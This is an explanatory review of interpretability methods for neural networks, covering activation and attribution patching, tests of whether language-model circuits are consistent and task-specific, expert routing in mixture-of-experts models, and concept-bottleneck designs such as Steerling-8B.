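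They instead select units by how much each contributes to the output in the full network. They estimate this either by multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient or by applying Integrated Gradients to the units with a baseline of zero, so an inactive unit always scores zero. To check the routes, they generated images that produced the strongest response when only a given route could vary. For a photograph of figs, routes chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs even with 98% of the units excluded, whereas most routes found by pruning produced something like noise.

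Selecting the right units for one image doesn't guarantee a route that holds across the class. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that routes from earlier methods, including the one just described, varied widely between images of the same class. They trained a second network to predict routes, designing it to carry class information from the deeper layers into the earlier ones. The predicted routes are more alike within a class, but some of that similarity comes from the second network's design rather than from the classifier.

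### A task in place of a class

To look for circuits in a language model, researchers usually replace the class with a task, such as naming the person who receives something. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should write "Mary". The correct answer token replaces the label, and researchers often compare its score with the score of a wrong answer, here "John". The circuit's units are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each token separately.

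The standard way to find the important units is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's output with the one saved from the first run.

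If $D$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the component is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}{D_{\text{Eiffel}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −3 for the Colosseum and 0.5 in the patched run. Patching the component raised $D$ from −3 to 0.5, which restored half of the 7-point difference between the two.

Activation patching is better controlled than deleting a component, because the inserted activation comes from a real and very similar prompt. But because the prompts are so similar, the method detects only what differs between them. Both prompts ask for a location, so patching would miss a component that recognises requests for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

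They also warn that the direction of the patch matters. Copying from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore "Paris", and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer, disrupting only one has no effect, so both look unnecessary. Language models have such backups. In one case, disrupting an important head caused another to replace much of its effect.

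The results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt and measure the effect. Some add random noise to the subject of the prompt instead of replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". On factual questions, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made one group of layers in GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important as replacement did. They recommend replacement because noise may disrupt the model's usual mechanisms. They also recommend measuring effects with logit differences, because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer.

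### A faster approximation

Patching needs a separate run for every component and every example, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. With 1,000 components and 1,000 examples, that is a million runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients:

$$\text{estimated change in } D = \big(a_{\text{Eiffel}} - a_{\text{Colosseum}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

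Here $a$ is the component's output, and the derivative comes from the Colosseum run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. Suppose the component's output is a single number, 2.0 in the Eiffel Tower run and 0.5 in the Colosseum run, and the derivative is 3. The estimated change is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, but the actual patch raised $D$ by only 3.5. The estimate is too high because it assumes that $D$ keeps rising at its initial rate.

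Errors like this can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching can also miss important components.

There are two common improvements. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does. *RelP* replaces the ordinary gradient with rules for passing the output score back through the layers.

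### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

If a task has its own circuit, mostly the same units should matter from one example to the next, and removing them should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks:

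| Task | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two two-digit numbers |
| Boolean logic | "true" or "false" for a logical expression |
| Indirect objects | The name of the person who receives something |
| Copying colours | The letter of the option that matches an object's colour in a passage |
| ARC Easy | The letter of the answer to a science question |
| ARC Challenge | The same, with harder questions |

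For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit by its estimated effect on the log-probability of the correct answer, with no foil answer for comparison. The top 10% of units formed that example's circuit, and units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits formed the task's circuit. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again for individual MLP neurons.

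Their measure of consistency, called reuse, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%. With units chosen at random, almost none would reach half of the examples, so reuse would be close to zero.

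To measure specificity, they removed a circuit by setting its outputs to zero, then tested the model on 200 new examples. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the specificity gap is 5 points. They also measured necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost when a task's circuit is removed instead of a random set with the same size and mix of components, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

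| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Only the components were consistent, but they were hardly specific to their tasks, unlike the neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the removals, setting each output to its average value instead of zero. The gap for components rose only to 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP, so setting outputs to zero does not explain why the gap was small.

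The choice of components may explain some of it, though. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them and no attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would presumably ruin any task, so a small specificity gap is almost inevitable. Only two MLP blocks are left for the random set, so it can't match the circuit's mix of components, which makes the high necessity score hard to interpret.

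RelP's circuits contain more attention heads. With RelP, the gap was 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models, but about 1 point or less in the other three. RelP's component circuits also did little more harm than random sets. The evidence that components are not specific is therefore less conclusive than the 0.7-point gap suggests. The neuron results don't have this problem, because each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to draw a matching set from.

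Even if tasks share most of their components, some components might still be specific to one task. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components found in both circuits from those found in only one. Removing the components that addition did not share with the paired task reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

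The two attribution methods also disagreed about which units matter. Their scores for components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, 23% of the components in either method's circuit appeared in both, as did 16% of the neurons. By the same measure, EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. A published circuit diagram therefore depends partly on the attribution method used, even though both methods showed the same contrast between components and neurons.

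### Smaller units do not solve the problem

Li and Subramani also used EAP-IG to test sparse autoencoder features, each of which is meant to represent one idea, on Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, but they had the same weakness.

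The task of naming the recipient suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The model may well use a common procedure for the task, but a fixed list of features does not capture it.

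### Sharing as a way to generalise

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation of overlapping circuits, which are a failure only if each task should have its own. A model might instead learn a few general operations, such as finding a relevant earlier word and copying it, and combine them to handle new tasks. They cite an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium in which 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for naming a recipient were also used for a task about coloured objects. Yu and colleagues' class routes also overlapped, since every class used all of the lower layers.

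This is plausible, but overlap alone doesn't show whether tasks share a method or only use components that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, whose role Li and Subramani did not investigate. One of the three attention heads sent most of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, which doesn't look like a method shared by addition and science questions. If sharing does explain generalisation, the amount of overlap between two tasks might predict whether training on one improves the other. Researchers could test this.

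Either way, a circuit made of parts that every task uses does not explain how the model performs any particular task. It also makes a poor target for repairs, because changing those parts to fix one behaviour could damage others.

### From one answer token to a paragraph

All six tasks have a short correct answer, three of them are multiple choice, and Li and Subramani judge accuracy by the single most probable next token. They acknowledge that no task involves open-ended generation or several steps. The study therefore tests language models used much like classifiers. Open-ended text can't explain the study's problems with specificity, and the high reuse they found for components might not extend to such text.

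Patching needs only a score, so it could use the log-probability of a whole film summary minus that of a contrasting one. The difficulty is deciding which task the circuit performs. Writing "The reviewer enjoyed the acting but found the plot thin" might involve recalling the praise, recalling the complaint, joining them with "but" and ending the sentence. One circuit for all ten words would combine these tasks, and ten separate circuits might have little in common. Holding the earlier words fixed would also hide any effect on "thin" that comes from changing them.

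Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use circuit tracing to produce attribution graphs. These graphs do not require a defined task, because each covers a single prompt and ends at an output logit. For the film summary, a user could trace the logit of "but" after "The reviewer enjoyed the acting". The graph would explain the score of that word, not the whole sentence.

A graph for one prompt also can't show that the model handles other reviews the same way. To support that claim, researchers have to look for the same structure in many graphs, which brings back the question of consistency. Li and Subramani's results for sparse features are a reason for caution, but they did not test the features used in attribution graphs.

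### Expert routing as a visible route

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can record which experts the router picks for each token, without choosing a target score or estimating any unit's contribution. If different kinds of text reliably went to different experts, the model would have something close to class routes.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, looked for such a division by language. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same school mathematics problems in ten languages and listed the 30 experts that each language used most. Languages with plenty of training data, such as English, shared almost none of their listed experts with languages that had little, such as Bengali and Swahili. But English and Chinese also shared very few, and a list of 30 covers only a small part of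 a model with thousands of experts. The separation looks less absolute when the experts are compared layer by layer. The table shows the overlap with English, where 1 means identical sets.

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

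Overlap was lowest in the late layers, where the model is closest to choosing a word in a particular language. It was usually higher in the middle layers, which would make sense if part of their computation was mathematical.

Frequent use does not show that an expert is specialised. Zheng and colleagues also trained 128 experts, selected mainly for their association with Bengali, on Bengali text. The model's score on Bengali questions rose from 51.5 to 54.2, but training 128 random experts on Bengali raised it to 53.5, and training experts selected for Russian on Russian text raised it to 53.6. These small differences are weak evidence that Bengali depends on its own experts.

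There is less evidence for routing by task. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues proved that a one-layer model can send each kind of fact to its own expert, for example one for "Paris is in France" and another for "Hindi is spoken widely in India". The proof constructs such a model but does not show that ordinary training would produce it. In their experiments on artificial data, tasks corresponded to experts much more clearly when training explicitly rewarded routing by task. They also cite an earlier study of Qwen 1.5-MoE that found experts specialising in pairs such as countries and their capitals.

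Recording routes works as well for a paragraph as for a label, because the router selects experts for every token. A researcher could log which experts the model used for each word of a thousand film summaries. To find out whether praise and complaints take different routes, the researcher would also have to label the words that express each, then disable the experts involved to see whether the summaries change.

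## Building named concepts into the language model

A developer can build named concepts into a language model and make its predictions pass through them, instead of searching a trained model for concepts or circuits. This is straightforward for a classifier that needs only a few concepts. A model that writes text needs far more information than any set of named concepts supplies, so developers have added a second, unnamed channel. The more the model's predictions depend on that channel, the less the named concepts explain them.

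### The bottleneck in a classifier

A concept bottleneck splits a classifier into two steps. The first turns the input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The second computes the logit of each label $k$ from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum:

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\,c_i$$

Suppose the film classifier scores the review 0.9 for "praise for the acting" and 0.6 for "complaint about the plot". If the weights for "positive" are 3 and −2 and the constant $b_k$ is zero, the two concepts contribute 2.7 and −1.2, and the logit is 1.5. Someone who thinks the complaint is milder can lower its score to 0.3, knowing that the logit will rise to 2.1.

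Training such a model requires labelled examples that are also marked for every concept. Marking the concepts takes a lot of expert labour, as Li and Huai (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, then scored every text by the similarity between its embedding and each concept's embedding. Having a language model judge every pair of text and concept would have taken more than 266 million calls for their largest dataset.

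They then corrected the scores by setting a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed it under a class other than the text's true label. This raised accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.1% to 94.1%, and the result was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's on all four of their datasets. But the corrected scores partly reflect the label they are supposed to explain. For example, if "complaint about the plot" is listed under negative reviews, "Superb acting, though the plot runs thin" scores zero for that concept because its label is positive.

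### Why a short list is not enough for text

Sun and colleagues used between 208 and 476 concepts for each classification dataset. Suppose a language model had to write "The reviewer enjoyed the acting but found the plot thin" using only concepts such as "film reviews" and "praise for the acting". These concepts apply to the whole sentence, so the model would give the same next-word probabilities after "the" as after "enjoyed". It would also have no basis for choosing "enjoyed" over "liked". Concepts for grammar, names and position in the sentence would help, but someone would have to define and label them all.

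In 2024, Ismail and colleagues proposed a design for generative models that keeps the named concepts and adds an unnamed channel, which learns, without labels, whatever else the output requires. Training penalizes the model when the two carry the same information. The unnamed channel lets the model produce detailed output, but it also lets the model bypass the named concepts.

Sun and colleagues also adapted their bottleneck to text generation, converting existing language models instead of training new ones. They report that the converted models perform as well as standard ones. They also built a chatbot with concept neurons that detect toxic requests and let a user control the response. Such neurons are useful when a developer knows which property matters, but Madsen and colleagues object that concept sets of this kind are far too narrow for general text. For news articles, the concepts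 cover categories such as sport and business.

*Concept Layers* (2025) likewise describes that model as specific to its task. Its own method inserts a layer into an existing model. This layer projects the activations onto a set of concepts and back.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs attempted this at a much larger scale with its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B. The company offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the approach, and the results below are those it reported itself.

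Madsen and colleagues first needed concepts broad enough for general text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tag each one. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, received tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "informative". This produced 14 million distinct tags, which they grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

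The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all describe subject matter, and only about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the training corpus of about 11 billion passages. Mistral-Small rated these labels on passages the smaller model had not seen and gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. In small samples from the earlier stages, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although Mistral-Small's instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection.

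The labels apply to whole passages, not to words. If $k_t$ is the model's estimate that a concept is present at token $t$, training compares the label with the chance that the concept appears anywhere in the passage:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If the estimates are 0.5 at two tokens and 0 at the rest, the estimate for the passage is 0.75, no matter which two tokens they are. The model therefore learns from the labels which passages contain a concept, but not which words express it.

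### How the sum works

The concept layer sits near the end of the model, between the last transformer layer and the output layer that computes the logits. It divides the activation vector $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed directions that the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed directions are active at each position. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of token $y$ splits in the same way:

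$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for that token. The first term splits further into one contribution per named concept.

The table shows a constructed example for the word after "found the plot", with "clever" as the foil. The numbers are invented, not measured on Steerling-8B.

| Source | Logit of "thin" | Logit of "clever" | Difference |
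|---|---|---|---|
| Named: film reviews | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Named: story structure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Named: critical tone | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unnamed channel | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

"Film reviews" contributes more to "thin" than any other named concept, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers "thin" to "clever", because it contributes equally to both. "Critical tone" accounts for a third of that preference, and most of the rest comes from unnamed directions.

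The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the labelled directions. Anyone could split an ordinary language model's activations just as exactly by subtracting arbitrary directions and calling the remainder a residual. Steerling-8B could differ because of its training, which encourages the model to use the labelled directions and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less. How much it differs depends on how well that training worked.

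### Whether the names fit

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept library with nine people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. The participants tried to name the concept from the words alone and rated how recognisable it was. They judged 55% of their responses to reflect a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

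Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The study is good evidence that Mistral-Small names groups of words sensibly. But it tested only whether a name fits words in the training text, not whether the matching direction inside Steerling-8B represents that concept.

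As a closer test, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each named direction raises most. Mistral-Small, which had also written the names, rated how well the tokens matched them. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 for the base model and 3.81 after instruction training. A 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic, and a 4 means that most fit. The typical name is therefore roughly right, though an average can hide many poor ones. Even a high rating would not rule out the hidden extra information that Madsen and colleagues warn about.

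The model's error when detecting concepts in new passages was 0.002, where 0 is perfect. This is weak evidence that it detects concepts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model can get a low error by nearly always predicting absence. If a passage has about eight labels, roughly the number the labelling model assigned, giving every concept the same tiny probability without reading the text would produce an error of about 0.0023.

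### How much the unnamed channel carries

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues use

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The average was 88% for the base model and 89% after instruction training. These figures combine the named and unnamed channels, so they don't show how much the named concepts contribute. In the constructed example, the formula gives 90% for "thin", and the named concepts supply 38 of those points. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 to the logit and the unnamed channel 4.4, the result would still be 90%.

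This is a serious possibility because the training method teaches the unnamed channel to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out, so the residual can shrink just because that channel has absorbed it. In one experiment on a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues kept the same named concepts but gave the unnamed channel a fuller set of parameters, and the combined share rose from about 80% to 90%. The measure can therefore improve a lot without the named concepts explaining any more.

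Removing the residual makes the share 100% by construction, but it also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so the two concept channels evidently lacked something the model needed.

The named and unnamed channels can also carry overlapping information. A penalty during training discourages only linear relationships between them. The measured overlap, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 after instruction training. (The paper calls this a decrease, although it also acknowledges that the overlap grew.) If the unnamed channel also represents a critical tone, for example, the named concept's contribution understates how much that tone mattered, and removing the named concept would leave part of the tone in place.

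### From one token to a choice of words

For a longer passage, Steerling-8B's explanation adds up each concept's contributions to the logits of the tokens it wrote:

$$\Gamma_i = \sum_t k_{i,t}\,K_i\cdot W_{y_t}$$

Here $K_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $k_{i,t}$ is its activation at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token written there. The total uses raw logits and does not compare them with a foil. In the film summary, "film reviews" could rank first by raising the logit of the written token at every position, even if it raised the logits of the alternatives equally. Users could fix this by subtracting the contributions to a chosen foil. The result would still be exact, which is an advantage over estimating the contrast from gradients.

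A foil would not help with decisions that span several words, such as whether to mention the plot. The contributions to "thin" don't show whether the complaint came from the review, a request for a balanced summary or the words already written. The 32 transformer layers that produce the concept activations come before the sum and remain opaque. For a similar reason, Yang wants several readable checkpoints instead of one.

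Researchers can use the sum to predict precisely how removing a concept would change a single step. In the constructed example, removing "critical tone" lowers the logit of "thin" by exactly 0.6 if the unnamed channel and the residual stay fixed. To find out whether the concept matters to the whole answer, researchers would still have to remove it throughout an ordinary run. Madsen and colleagues instead tested steering, by adding a large amount of a concept.

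### Steering tests

They picked 72 concepts at random and added each one's direction to the activations in the model's later layers while it generated 128 tokens. Mistral-Small scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
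| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse writing. Building a concept into the architecture was not enough to make it controllable, since about a third of the less common concepts never became active in the pretrained model, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They concluded that the model could not respond properly because it had never been steered this way during training.

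The further training therefore included phases that taught the model to activate an added concept and to favour words associated with it. In a separate comparison, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 with almost no change in general ability. But the final steered model scored about the same as the pretrained model given a plain description in the prompt.

The improvement is evidence of better control but, as with other steering results, not of what the model uses when nobody adds a concept.

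### What it costs

The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. In the smallest model that Madsen and colleagues trained, it held 89%, and they expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. That forecast is for a fixed number of concepts, but they also hope to expand to millions of concepts, which would raise the share.

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. It gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six, partly different, benchmarks for the versions trained to follow instructions.

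| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's average is about 11% below its peers', which is respectable given the difference in computing power. After instruction training, the gap grows to 26%. The peers are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the comparison doesn't show that a leading model could include a concept layer without losing ability.

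It also does not isolate how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to masking too much of the text during pretraining and including too little mathematics and code. Further training on a better mixture raised its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 14% to 44%.

Madsen and colleagues ran a better test on smaller models, training versions with and without the concept layer on the same data. They fitted curves to see how the loss (prediction error) falls as the computing budget $C$ grows. For ordinary left-to-right models, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without the layer and $C^{-0.070}$ with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. The loss fell slightly faster with the layer, which they attribute to the burden that a fixed library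 places on the smallest models, not to any benefit from the concepts. There was no sign of a penalty that grows with scale.

The computing budgets they list for these smaller models differ by a factor of only about 50, although they describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude. The range they covered both with and without the layer is about tenfold. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of the listed budgets. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the smaller models.

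The interpretability measures also improved with scale in the smaller models, including the share that combines named and unnamed concepts. Predictions for Steerling-8B were less consistent. Its overlap between the two channels was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted from computing power alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and training data.

Guide Labs has released both the base and instruction-trained models, so other researchers can measure the share of each logit that comes from named concepts. Measuring how much the concept layer reduces performance at this size would be more expensive, because someone would have to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without that layer.
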